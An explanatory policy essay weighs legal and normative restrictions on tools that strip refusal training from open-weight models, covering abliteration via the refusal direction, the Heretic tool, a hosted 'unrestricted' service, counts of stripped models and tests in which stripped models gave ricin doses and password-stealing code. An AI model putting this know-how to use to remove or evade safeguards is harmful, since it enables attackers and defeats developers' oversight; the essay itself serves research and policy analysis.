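# Whether Law or Norms Should Restrict Tools That Remove Safety Training from Open-Weight AI Models

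## Safety training, open weights and how refusals are removed

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer publishes its numerical parameters, so that anyone can download, run and change it. Developers usually train such models to refuse requests they consider harmful, such as a request for instructions on building a bomb. A removal tool is software that removes those refusals. Since late 2025, free tools have done this automatically, sometimes within minutes. The resulting models are useful to security researchers whose work involves harmful material, but they answer someone planning a crime just as readily. Legislators have only begun to consider whether the law should restrict these tools or whether companies and research communities should do so through their own rules. In late April 2026, members of the US House of Representatives attended a demonstration of models without refusals,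 according to NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026).

### What weights are, and what publishing them does

A language model converts the user's words into numbers, passes them through many layers of calculation and turns the result into the next fragment of text, repeating the process until the reply is complete. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that fix how each layer calculates. NPR likens them to knobs and dials in a machine, though a model has several billion of them. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the output comes closer to what the developer wants. The model's knowledge and abilities are spread across the whole set of weights rather than stored in single weights that one could look up, and anyone with a copy of the weights file has the model.

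The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research survey commissioned by the British government and led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sets out a scale of how much access developers give to their models. Some developers keep a model entirely to themselves. Others let outsiders use it through a chat application, send it requests from their own programs, or retrain it on the company's machines. An open-weight release goes further, because users receive the file containing the model's weights. People often call such models "open source", but *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026) describes the term as imprecise shorthand, since developers usually withhold the training data and code.

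Open weights have considerable benefits. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so publishing one gives universities, small firms and poorer countries something they could not afford to build. They can adapt it to a minority language or to medical notes, keep confidential data on their own machines, and look inside it for flaws. Many people use these models. Hall cites a Mozilla report on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, where seven of the ten most-used models in August 2026 were Chinese-built and open-weight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda from more than 100 contributors in 13 countries, puts open-weight models only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the capability.

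Developers who release a model's weights give up control of it. Once people have copied the file, no one can recall the copies. Model-hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete a model from their own pages, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts that as a significant barrier to casual wrongdoers, but a determined person can still find a copy that somebody else has stored or reposted. The developer also can't see what users do, because the model runs on their machines and needs no internet connection. A company that finds a flaw in a closed model can fix it for every user by changing the model on its own servers. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected file and hope that people switch, and anyone who prefers the flawed version can keep it.

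### Safety training and the safeguards outside the model

In the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to continue text by training on vast quantities of writing, and it is shaped by whatever that writing contains about poisons or malware. Safety training comes afterwards, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate the model's replies, favouring refusals when a request looks harmful, and training shifts the weights towards highly rated replies. Developers add adversarial training, in which they collect prompts that have tricked the model into complying and train it to refuse them.

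People can get past the refusals that safety training produces without tampering with the model, by using jailbreaks, which are prompts worded so that the model complies where it would normally refuse. NPR mentions harmful requests posed as poems, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a crowdsourcing effort that gathered over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. A jailbreak leaves the weights unchanged, so the next user still has to find a prompt that works, whereas a removal tool changes the weights so that a plain question is enough from then on.

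Companies that run models on their own servers have safeguards besides refusals. They filter requests and replies, watch for patterns of abuse, keep logs, and close the accounts of people who misuse the service. These safeguards are programs and staff procedures separate from the weights, so even an unaltered model runs without them on a private computer.

Arguments about removal tools often blur the difference between refusals trained into a model and safeguards that operate outside it. A person who downloads an intact open-weight model already has a copy without the external filters, logging and account bans. The trained refusals are part of the downloaded weights, and a removal tool targets only those. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of stripped models (open-weight models whose refusals someone has removed), likewise covers techniques that target refusal behaviour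 in the weights and leaves out external filters. A hosted service, meaning a company that runs a stripped model on its own machines and sells access to it, can choose to restore outer safeguards by logging and filtering its customers' requests.

### Retraining and direct editing

One way to remove a model's refusals is to train it further on examples in which the replies comply, such as a collection of conversations with the refusals filtered out. Safety training shifts the weights towards refusal late in the model's training, and further training can shift them back towards compliance. This can happen by accident. Qi and colleagues, in a 2023 paper that 10a Labs cites, reported that further training compromises safety "even when users do not intend to". Retraining uses ordinary software, the same that a law firm might use to adapt a model to legal drafting.

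The other way is abliteration, a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration", which edits the weights directly, without retraining. A person or tool identifies what in the model's internal computation produces refusals and changes the weights so that it no longer has an effect. Some producers then merge the already stripped model with other models to improve abilities such as reasoning.

### Why editing works

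Arditi, Obeso, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that refusal depends on a single direction in a model's internal activations. If refusal were instead involved in everything a model does, abliteration would badly damage the model's other abilities.

As a model processes a request, each layer passes on a long list of numbers. This list can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number, and a "direction" in that space is a fixed pattern of change across the whole list. Arditi and colleagues identified one direction tied to refusal in each chat model they studied. They suppressed it while the models answered 100 harmful instructions from a public test set called JailbreakBench. The models had previously refused nearly all of these instructions, but with the direction suppressed they refused fewer and gave unsafe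 answers. When the researchers instead added the direction while the models handled harmless instructions, the models began to refuse those. These results indicate that refusal depends on the direction and that adding the direction is enough to cause refusal.

Those tests altered the models' activity only while the models were running. Abliteration applies the same insight to the weights, so the change lasts. People can run and copy the edited file like any other model file.

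Later work found that more than one direction can control refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) tested models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, and in all of them found regions of the space, with up to five dimensions, where every direction controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 sets of refusals, including safety refusals and replies that decline because the question is unclear or beyond the model's abilities. The sets had distinct directions, and those for safety refusals were closer to one another than to the rest. Yet pushing a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing more harmful requests and refusing more harmless ones. Suppression left components of refusal in place. The paper explains these results by a shared core of internal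 features, plus others that belong to one category and shape the style of the refusal.

Describing refusal as "a single direction" is too simple, and a crude edit would probably leave some refusals in place. These corrections change little for the question of restricting tools, though, because an edit still has to target only a handful of dimensions among thousands.

There is also some evidence on why so much else in a model survives when refusals are removed. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, summarises 2025 work by Zhao and colleagues, who showed by experiment that the internal signal marking a request as harmful and the signal leading to refusal are distinct mechanisms. Jailbreaks that suppress refusal can leave the harmfulness signal intact. The result, as summarised there, concerns jailbreaks. Extending it to abliterated models is an inference, though a natural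 one, since abliteration targets refusal and leaves the recognition of harm alone.

### What automation changed

Until late 2025, 10a Labs reports, stripping a model of its safety training took programming skill and a working knowledge of the model's internals. Noam Schwartz, chief executive of the AI security company Alice, told NPR that it had been work for a senior data scientist at a leading lab. That is probably too strong, since amateurs could learn to do it. By 10a Labs' count, roughly 640 producers had already published stripped models on Hugging Face, some of them since January 2024, and probably few were senior staff at leading labs.

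In late 2025, German software developer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released a free program called Heretic on the code-sharing site GitHub. It automates abliteration from start to finish, so users no longer have to learn most of what the technique required. 10a Labs says the user runs a single command, while NPR says the process takes two lines of instructions and as little as a few minutes. Schwartz said that a laptop costing about 400 dollars is enough, which can only be true of the smaller models.

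10a Labs found no models made with Heretic in October 2025, but in November the tool accounted for more than half of the new stripped models the firm identified on Hugging Face. The exact share is uncertain because the firm relied on producers' descriptions of their uploads, and about a fifth of all the original stripped models it collected gave no sign of the technique used. Those models are too few to explain a rise from none to more than half in one month.

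Making stripped models became easier, but using them had already been fairly easy for some time because redistributors repackage other people's stripped models to run on ordinary computers. The busiest redistributor had been doing this since January 2024. Someone who wants answers and does not much care which model supplies them can download a finished model without using a removal tool. Heretic matters more to someone who wants a particular model stripped, such as one released yesterday, and does not want to wait for somebody else to do it.

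Weidmann defended the program on principle. He told NPR that AI models are tools for processing and retrieving information, like a search engine, and that criminal use follows from their being tools. He objected to very few companies deciding what is acceptable, and argued that existing power structures would become permanent if only the powerful had unrestricted models. He was also working to keep Heretic available in case hosting sites took abliterated models down. The Free Press Journal (2026) reported that he died in late November 2026.

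### What removal does not add

Removing a model's refusals exposes only knowledge the model already had. Editing the weights directly adds no new information, and retraining on compliant replies mainly changes which questions the model will answer. If the original model had too little knowledge of virology to help anyone with a pathogen, the modified version will try to answer but still be no help, and its answer may sound confident but be wrong.

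This limit is weaker when retraining does more than remove refusals. Someone who already has specialist material can train a model on it, though the added knowledge then comes from that material rather than from the removal of refusals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists training a model to perform better at harmful tasks among the risks of open weights.

Some developers now filter hazardous material out of the training data as well as training models to refuse, so that a model stripped of its refusals can provide less dangerous information. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering can be ten times as effective against hostile retraining as defences that developers add after training, although it may also remove useful abilities and seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. The *2026 Singapore Consensus* calls careful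 filtering the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release. OpenAI used some protections of this general kind in its two gpt-oss models, released in August 2025. The company reported that even versions retrained for harmful purposes did not reach its thresholds for high capability. This is a developer's report on its own product, but it shows that removing safety training may yield little when the original model has few dangerous capabilities.

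As open-weight models improve, removing their safety training exposes greater capabilities, even if the removal tools do not improve. The *2026 Singapore Consensus* notes that AI capabilities open to biological and chemical misuse have passed those of PhD-level experts on some benchmarks, and that developers distribute these capabilities with safeguards that people can consistently circumvent.

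## What a restriction could apply to, and the argument for one

Critics of removal tools want to restrict different things. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, says there may need to be conversations with Hugging Face about offering stripped models to everyone. In *Guardrails Under Test*, an article about terrorist misuse of AI, Hadley (2026) argues that developers should test whether a model resists abliteration before they release it, and that legal obligations should extend to the companies that run models for paying customers. A rule that suits one of these targets could be useless or damaging if applied to another.

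### From the research paper to the crime

The table lists what a rule could reach, in rough order from the discovery to the crime.

| Object | What it does | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Research paper | Explains how refusal works inside a model | Its authors and publisher |
| General analysis library | Lets programmers inspect and alter any model's internal activity | Its programmers and the code-sharing site |
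| Removal tool | Takes away a model's trained refusals | Its programmers and the code-sharing site |
| Stripped model | Answers requests that the original would refuse | Its producer and the model-hosting site |
| Repackaged copy | Makes a stripped model run on an ordinary computer | The redistributor and the model-hosting site |
| Hosted service | Sells access to a stripped model over the internet | The company that runs it |
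| Harmful use | Turns the model's answers into fraud, an attack or some other injury | The user |

Control over most of these objects lasts only until somebody copies them. Hadley notes that the developer of a closed model can restrict or withdraw it. A company that runs a stripped model as a hosted service can do the same, even though the laboratory that trained the original has lost that power.

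That laboratory still has some influence through its licence. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) describes how developers bind users by listing forbidden content and uses in their licences and terms of service. Enforcement is uneven, and a developer can hardly enforce a licence against a user it can't detect.

GitHub and Hugging Face together host much of the code and many of the models in the table, so these two companies could restrict a large part of the supply without any new law. GitHub has so far declined to do so. The law firm Akerman quotes GitHub's position that code open to misuse has "educational value" and benefits security researchers overall.

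### Three legal tests

The law has three broad ways to decide whether to restrict a dual-use tool, meaning one with both lawful and harmful uses.

A capability test is based on what the tool can do, regardless of what its maker intended. Export controls on encryption worked partly this way. Programmers can tell clearly in advance whether the test covers their tool, but the same rule applies to a researcher and a criminal who have the same software.

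A primary-purpose test classifies a tool by what its maker mainly designed or marketed it to do, as American copyright law does for tools that break digital locks. Hugging Face's content policy similarly prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Stokel-Walker notes that someone who strips out a model's safeguards has not necessarily designed it for any of those things. In early October 2026 the site took down a model whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. Other models by the same uploader, with labels such as "unrestricted", stayed up, as did several that other people openly marketed for attacks. Hugging Face did not explain the difference. If the label decides the matter, an uploader can comply by renaming the model.

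A knowledge or intent test would restrict suppliers based on their state of mind, as some laws on hacking tools do. How many suppliers it covers depends heavily on the degree of knowledge required. Nearly anyone who gives away useful software knows that some of its users will be criminals. Far fewer know that a particular user is planning a crime, and fewer still want the crime to happen.

### Where the tests disagree

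A tool like Heretic, which removes a model's safety training with a single command, is the easiest case. A capability test would cover it, but would also cover ordinary retraining software, which can remove refusals too. Legislators would need another threshold, such as how little skill the user needs. The primary-purpose test separates the two well, because removing refusals is nearly all that Heretic does. Its defenders could reply that its purpose is research or freedom from censorship, which shifts the question from what the program does to why people want it. A knowledge test probably wouldn't cover the tool's developer unless general awareness of misuse is enough. NPR reports that a user of a cybercrime forum recommended Heretic to someone who wanted help with scam calls. A developer who learns of this knows that criminals are interested in the tool, but not who they are.

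Suppose next that a redistributor runs an automated converter, which repackages any model sent to it so that the model can run on a home computer. The converter removes no refusals, and its purpose is the same whether or not a model's refusals have already been removed. Neither a capability test aimed at removal nor a primary-purpose test would cover it. Only a knowledge test has much chance of covering it, and even that could fail because the owner may never have looked at the list of files. Many producers do label their models "abliterated" or "uncensored", so a law could require the owner to filter for those words or to act on complaints, though producers could avoid the filter by dropping the words.

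A developer may also keep a private version without refusals. Wright (2026), in *AI's ‘Abliteration’ Problem Is Bigger Than China*, reports that Anthropic made an abliterated copy of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to test how easily attackers could get round its safeguards. A test based on capability would treat this copy the same as one held by a criminal, while a test based on purpose or intent would favour Anthropic. A law against distributing stripped models would not affect a copy that stays inside a company. A law against making or possessing them would need an exemption for safety testing, and somebody would have to decide whether amateurs qualify.

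Political censorship is a harder case. A Chinese-built model may decline to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, and most democracies would want to protect a person who removes that refusal. A primary-purpose test would presumably allow a tool that removed only political refusals, but such a tool may be difficult to build. If political refusals behave like the categories that *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compared, removing them will tend to weaken safety refusals too. A maker who knew this could pass a primary-purpose test but might still fail a knowledge test.

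Finally, a developer can publish a model that was never trained to refuse requests. A law on removal tools wouldn't apply, because nobody has removed anything, yet the model may answer the same questions as one whose safety training was removed. Developers could easily avoid the law by publishing a model as it stood before safety training. A test of the model's capabilities would treat both cases alike, but it would also cover the raw models that many researchers start from.

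### Abliteration, a company that sells access

Abliteration, a start-up in Palo Alto, California, is named after the technique. It runs stripped models and sells access to them through a web browser or a connection to the customer's own software. At the end of August 2026 it launched a version of GLM-5.3. According to *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026), the company advertised it for offensive cyber work, testing AI agents and red teaming, which means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find weak points. The market appears to be developers tired of mainstream models refusing harmless questions about security or biology. *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026) adds that the company sees strong demand for testing the kind of AI agents that banks and other large firms use, for example to find out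 whether a hostile prompt can make an agent do something it isn't authorized to do.

Access is cheap, with plans listed at 10 and 25 dollars a month on the company's sales page, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*. In October the company added a less expensive model based on one from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. Wright (2026) points out in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI’* that the launch came the same week researchers disclosed two serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind roughly seven in ten websites.

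A spokesperson told Wright that the service's models still will not write text describing child sexual abuse material or self-harm, and that they cannot produce images or video. The customer sets any other limits. According to the company's definition page, *Abliterated AI*, business customers can add their own policies, usage quotas and audit logs. These controls are optional, so a thief could use a model with no supervision. Wright reports that TechCrunch got the service to write code for stealing passwords from the Chrome browser and to help with cultivating a dangerous pathogen. TechCrunch's test did not establish whether the pathogen advice would have worked.

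Abliteration has also given up much of the oversight that hosting makes possible. For ordinary access, it stores neither prompts nor replies, according to *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It*, and it does not require standard identity checks. It says that such checks are poor at separating legitimate customers from abusive ones and that barriers to access could shut out smaller providers. Security firms have good reason to keep details of their clients' weaknesses off another company's servers, but investigators of a crime may find no record of what the customer asked.

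One of Abliteration.ai's founders, identified only as Devon, argues that the service lets defenders "move as fast as possible" by imitating attackers. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* also cites Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert who compares abliterated models to sociopaths and expects people to use them for harm. Some security firms value these models for advanced red teaming, while others see less need for them and prefer to retrain existing models.

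Chris McGuire, who studies China and emerging technologies at the Council on Foreign Relations, objects to the business itself. In a post that Wright quotes, he found it alarming that American companies were "commercializing access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation" and that American technology was helping people develop and run these models. At the time, no federal policy required developers to build in particular safeguards.

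Closing Abliteration could limit who can use stripped models, which weakens the objection to McGuire that other stripped versions of GLM-5.3 are already public. The strongest open-weight models are far too large to run on a home computer, but a hosted service gives anyone with 10 dollars access to them. An American company with paying customers is also much easier to regulate than a file with thousands of copies, and requiring it to keep logs or check identities would not restrict research papers or code.

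### Four premises

The general argument for restriction needs four premises:

1. Removal tools increase the supply of stripped models.
2. A larger supply causes more harm.
3. A rule would reduce the supply or the use of these models.
4. The harm avoided would exceed the loss to research and speech.

Let *M* be the harm that removal tools add in a year, *r* the share of that harm that a rule would prevent, and *C* the yearly losses the rule would cause, including any defensive work it stops. The rule is worth having only if *r* × *M* > *C*. A rule that prevents a tenth of the harm could therefore be worth having if *M* includes even a small chance of an engineered epidemic, while even a perfectly effective rule would not be if *M* were close to zero.

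"Supply" in the first premise could mean the number of files, the variety of models, or the delay between a model's release and the appearance of a stripped version. The number of files is the easiest to count but probably the least informative, since every repackaged copy adds to it. Better evidence would be many new producers with no earlier experience, or stripped versions that appear within days of a release when they used to take months. The premise would be doubtful if established producers had merely switched to the new tools and their output had grown no faster than the number of open-weight models.

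The second premise is about marginal risk, the harm that occurs with a tool beyond what would have occurred without it, given the alternatives. A bomb-maker who used a stripped model adds nothing to marginal risk if a jailbreak, a web search or an older stripped model would have served just as well. In remarks to Stokel-Walker, Woodward accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he sees a difference between that and unrestricted distribution on a mass scale. His remarks suggest that the added harm is likely to come from people with enough malice to ask but too little skill or patience to get past a refusal. Good evidence for the premise would be cases in which an offender failed with ordinary chatbots and then succeeded with a stripped model, or experiments comparing how far similar groups get with different tools. Cases in which offenders used intact chatbots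 throughout would count against it, as would evidence that defenders with stripped models prevent more harm than attackers cause.

Even if the tools do add harm, a rule may not reduce it. The main threat to the third premise is displacement, in which people respond to a rule by moving to another place, tool or supplier. A fall in downloads from Hugging Face would therefore be weak evidence by itself that a rule had worked, because the same people might be getting the same files elsewhere. Stronger evidence would have to show that fewer people used stripped models at all, or that stripped versions of new models took longer to spread. The premise could still hold if some supply remained, since a delay or a little inconvenience might deter the casual users who matter most for marginal risk. The premise is most plausible for hosted services and least plausible for a program that thousands of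 people have already copied.

Much of the loss in the fourth premise would come from a chilling effect, in which people abandon or hide lawful work because they fear a rule might apply to them. This can happen even if prosecutors never charge a researcher. A vague primary-purpose test could cause it, as could a knowledge test that treats publishing a method as helping anyone who later misuses it. Evidence of a serious effect would include researchers withdrawing code, dropping projects or no longer sharing results after a similar law passes. The loss is smaller if they carry on as before, perhaps because a safe harbour protects good-faith research or because developers give them supervised access. Abandoned work is hard to count, so finding few cases is weak evidence that nothing was lost.

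### Weidmann's objection, and Arditi's doubts

Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, rejected the idea that removing safety training turns a model into a weapon. "It turns a model into an answering machine," he told Stokel-Walker, and he called the training "censorship". He also maintained that most of the demand for stripped models comes from legitimate research, according to the Taiwanese news report *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026). People run the models privately, so he can't have known this with any confidence, and neither can anyone who thinks that most users are criminals. Woodward, despite his worries, agrees that unrestricted models help security professionals investigate vulnerabilities.

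If a model is a tool for retrieving information, as Weidmann argued, responsibility lies with the person who misuses the answer, and the law should stay at the bottom row of the table. This argument relies heavily on his comparison with a search engine, which is only partly convincing. A search engine finds pages that other people wrote, while a language model can write malware to order and adapt a plan to the user's circumstances, and may also encourage the user. Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, the counter-terrorism research consortium that held the demonstration for members of Congress, told NPR that this encouragement worried him more than the information. He described stripped models responding to a plan to build a bomb by calling it a great idea.

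Weidmann's fear of concentrated power is the more serious objection, because it could hold even if stripped models do cause harm. Under a ban on distribution, the laboratories that train models and the governments that can obtain them would still have versions without refusals. Everybody else would have to accept the refusals the laboratories chose, which in his view produces a stifling intellectual climate. Anthropic's private copy of GLM-5.3 is a mild example. The objection is strongest for refusals on political or moral questions, where a company's caution could narrow what people can discuss. It is much weaker for refusals to explain how to grow a pathogen, since it is hard to see how withholding those instructions from the public entrenches anyone's rule. The objection is therefore a better argument for limiting refusals to fewer subjects and giving more people a say in choosing them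 than for having none.

Someone could accept the case for open weights and still want the refusals to stay in place. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip-maker Nvidia, made that case in an open letter in July 2026, which Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face endorsed and OpenAI and Anthropic did not. As Wright reports, Huang argued that start-ups and universities can build on advanced models without paying to train their own, and that a broad community of researchers makes effective safeguards more likely. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology whom 何 cites, thinks the possible benefits of models without safety training do not outweigh the risks, partly because nobody can control a model after its release.

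Andrew Arditi, whose work on the refusal direction underlies abliteration, has not taken a side. "I honestly feel a bit torn," he told Stokel-Walker in November 2026. Stokel-Walker reports that Arditi wants something between complete developer control and the removal of almost every restriction, and that he favours research into customising a model without taking away all its safeguards. A hospital might then have a model that discusses lethal doses freely but still refuses to write malware. Abliteration's product instead removes nearly all the refusals and leaves customers to put back the ones they want. Arditi's approach would need edits precise enough to remove one kind of refusal and leave the rest, and research on refusal so far suggests that this will be difficult.

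## How many stripped models exist and what they do in tests

The first premise, that removal tools increase the supply of stripped models, is the easiest of the four to check because most people who strip models publish them openly. The most detailed count comes from 10a Labs, which searched Hugging Face for 55 terms that tend to mark a model that doesn't refuse requests, some in Chinese or Japanese, and added everything published by 15 prolific producers. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, then sorted the 17,727 results. It classed 3,471 as original stripped models, dating from January 2024 to early March 2026, and 8,164 as repackaged copies, or about 2.4 copies for every original.

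No person checked a sample of GPT-5's decisions, so the error rate is unknown. GPT-5 rejected about 30 percent of the search results as irrelevant, so the search returned plenty of material that it could have misclassified. The count also leaves out private collections, direct downloads and Chinese sites such as ModelScope. It counts pages on Hugging Face rather than distinct sets of weights, so a producer who uploaded the same model twice added two to the total.

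10a Labs cites two 2025 papers with different counts. Sokhansanj profiled 8,608 stripped models, and Lin and colleagues identified about 11,000. Both totals are closer to 10a Labs' figure for originals and copies together than to its figure for originals alone, so they probably include many repackaged files. The evidence doesn't support an estimate much more precise than "several thousand originals". In 10a Labs' collection, 41 percent of the entries have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop or a home graphics card.

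### Before and after Heretic

Producers published about 89 new originals a month in the 22 months before Heretic appeared, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months afterwards. If the earlier rate would otherwise have continued, the tool added about 249 models a month, or about 1,120 in those four and a half months, which is nearly a third of all the originals in the count.

The true effect is probably smaller, because the rate just before Heretic was probably higher than 89 a month. That figure is an average over almost two years in which developers released many new open-weight models and interest in stripping them grew. The firm's data also suggest a higher rate. In November 2025, producers made 132 new originals with Heretic and about 106 in other ways. In early 2026, Heretic's share was 54 percent. If that share is applied to the average of 338 a month, roughly 155 models a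 month were made without Heretic, far more than 89.

With 155 as the baseline, the tool's contribution falls to about 183 models a month, or some 820 in all. This estimate could be too low, because about 38 percent of the originals carry no label naming a specific tool, and some of those may also have been made with Heretic. It could also be too high, because some people who used Heretic would otherwise have stripped the same model by an older method.

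Duplicates also inflate the figures. One producer applied Heretic to 72 families of models in 79 days, which added many files but perhaps little that users couldn't already get from a similar model. Producers sometimes delete old uploads, and those deleted before the search are missing from the counts for earlier months, which would make the rise look steeper than it was.

The number of producers is better evidence for the premise. 10a Labs reports a rise from roughly 640 producers to 1,055. Both figures appear to be running totals. If so, about 92 new producers appeared each month after Heretic's release, compared with 29 a month before it. Some may be existing producers with new accounts, but a threefold rise is hard to explain that way. Not all the newcomers stopped after one model. Just under half of Heretic's users did, compared with 69 to 75 percent of people who strip models by retraining.

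The first premise is therefore fairly well supported, even if the count of 1,120 models is too high. But the growth in supply does not explain the growth in use. The firm also counted 1,643 applications on GitHub that rely on stripped models, and it classed a quarter of these applications as openly malicious. People were creating about 30 such applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The increase accelerated in mid-2025, several months before Heretic existed.

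Installing models became easier in mid-2025, when Ollama, a free program with its own catalogue of models, had matured enough to let developers add a model to an application with a single command. Of the applications in the study, 43 percent mention Ollama in their documentation, while 14 percent mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. Thirty percent of the applications use a single family of stripped models, mainly because Ollama's catalogue offers it by default.

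This timing weakens the case for restricting removal tools, because it suggests that application developers already had enough stripped models and were waiting for an easier way to run them. However, the evidence covers only the first few months after Heretic's release and only applications whose code is public. It misses people who strip a model and talk to it at home, since they leave no record on GitHub.

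### The Financial Times test

In May 2026 the Financial Times used Heretic to remove the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3. This took less than ten minutes and no specialist hardware, according to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), The Irish Times' reprint of the newspaper's article. The altered model then gave the lethal dose of ricin, which the original had refused to discuss. In tests with the security company Alice, a stripped version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about releasing chlorine gas in a crowded building, wrote code for stealing credit card details and produced stories describing child sexual abuse.

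These answers differ in how much they help a criminal. Toxicology references list lethal doses, so refusing to state one protects very little. The model wrote the code and the stories on request, so a refusal would have prevented new material from being created. The newspaper did not report whether the code worked.

Weidmann told the Financial Times that people had used Heretic to make more than 3,500 models and that users had downloaded these 13 million times. His model count measures something different from 10a Labs' similar figure of 3,471, which covers every method of removal since January 2024. 10a Labs found only about 820 originals with Heretic's name by early March. Weidmann's total is from two months later and may include repackaged copies. The download figure is even harder to interpret and doesn't show how many people downloaded the models, since one person can download many models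 and automated systems can fetch the same file repeatedly.

Weidmann also said he had stripped Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. A delay that short would leave almost no time when only the version with refusals intact was available, although Weidmann wrote the tool and was presumably waiting for the model.

### How often stripped models comply

Models that their producers call "uncensored" may still refuse some requests. According to 10a Labs's summary of Sokhansanj's survey, stripped models complied with 74.1 percent of unsafe requests and refused or avoided the rest. The survey appeared in September 2025, before Heretic was released, and includes many models made by amateurs.

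Newer tools do not always do better. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, applied several editing methods to five pairs of models, each pair an older and a newer release from the same developer. An automatic judge then checked how many of 972 harmful prompts each edited model still refused. With methods that target a direction, the newer release's refusal rate ranged from 1 percentage point below the older one's to 37 points above it. With a newer method that doesn't rely on directions, the range was 26 points below to 34 points above. One edit of Gemma 4 made the model refuse more often than before.

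In Young's results, resistance to removal depends on the model and the method, and someone who fails with one method can try the next. The results don't suggest that safety training has become steadily harder to remove. If it had, the problem would shrink as people moved to newer models, and a law might be unnecessary. The tests also allowed only a fixed number of search attempts per model, which a patient person could exceed.

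Tech Against Terrorism, a counter-terrorism organisation, published a pilot test in July 2026 that graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, to requests a terrorist might make. Each request was a single question with no jailbreak or follow-up. The testers worded it in three ways: with an openly harmful purpose, with no stated purpose, and as a question from a researcher. Two of the models were stripped versions that other people had published. One complied with 89 percent of the requests and the other with all of them.

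The pilot recorded 17 percent compliance when the user admitted to a harmful purpose and 42 percent when the user made the same request while claiming to be a researcher. A would-be attacker can make that claim without any software. For someone willing to lie, a stripped model therefore raises the chance of an answer from about two in five to nine in ten or better. That is a real gain, but much smaller than the gain over 17 percent. Follow-up questions and jailbreaks would probably narrow the gap further.

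The pilot also graded how useful the answers were. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond what a web search would turn up. Only two of the 27 were stripped models, so at least 13 of those 15 still had their safety training. This weakens the second premise, that a larger supply of stripped models causes more harm. It doesn't remove the difference in reliability between stripped and intact models, because a model needed to give only one such answer in a long test to be counted among the 15.

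### Why compliance is not ability

A compliance test measures whether a model attempts a task, not whether it succeeds. Young's paper cites an experiment in which removing refusals raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47, but raised its score on a set of security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50. The paper also cites work on stripped coding models, which complied with requests to insert security flaws into programs, but their success rate was limited by their size.

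Editing can also damage a model, though the damage varies widely. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* reports scores on 1,000 general-knowledge questions for six models of 8 to 32 billion parameters.

In that 2026 paper, suppressing the refusal direction moved no model's score by more than 2.1 percentage points, and four of the six scored slightly higher. Mathematical ability is easier to damage. Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, tested models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on school-level math word problems and found changes ranging from a gain of 1.5 points to a loss of 18.8, depending on the model and the tool. Two of the tools lowered scores by less than a third of a point on average, so a careful user can avoid most of the loss, but someone who downloads a model stripped by a stranger may not know how badly it was damaged.

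Removing safety training can also shift a model's judgement. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, collected 21,600 predictions about whether shares on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall in the coming week, half from two intact models and half from their stripped versions. The intact models never refused this task, so any difference had to be a side effect. The stripped versions predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points in one model family and 7.4 in the other. They also used fewer words expressing uncertainty when they criticised their own predictions. They followed instructions about as well as the originals, and neither version showed any skill at picking shares.

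Nobody has shown that this optimism carries over from shares to criminal plans. If it does, stripped models could encourage a bomb-maker, as Samuel Hunter worries, but they would also be worse at identifying what will go wrong with the plan.

### How capable the originals are

Since removal adds little ability, the danger of a stripped model depends mostly on what the original could do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how well open-weight models carry out cyberattacks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the best ones 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On short tasks, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, matched closed models from February. On a simulated attack against a company network, which would take a human expert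 about 20 hours, it got about as far as a closed model from the previous November.

The simulated network had no staff trying to stop the attack, so an attack that succeeded there might fail against a well-defended company. The estimate also rests on two recent open-weight models. AISI warned that it could not predict whether open models would match the large jump that two closed models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, had made in April 2026. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release and gave it only to selected defenders.

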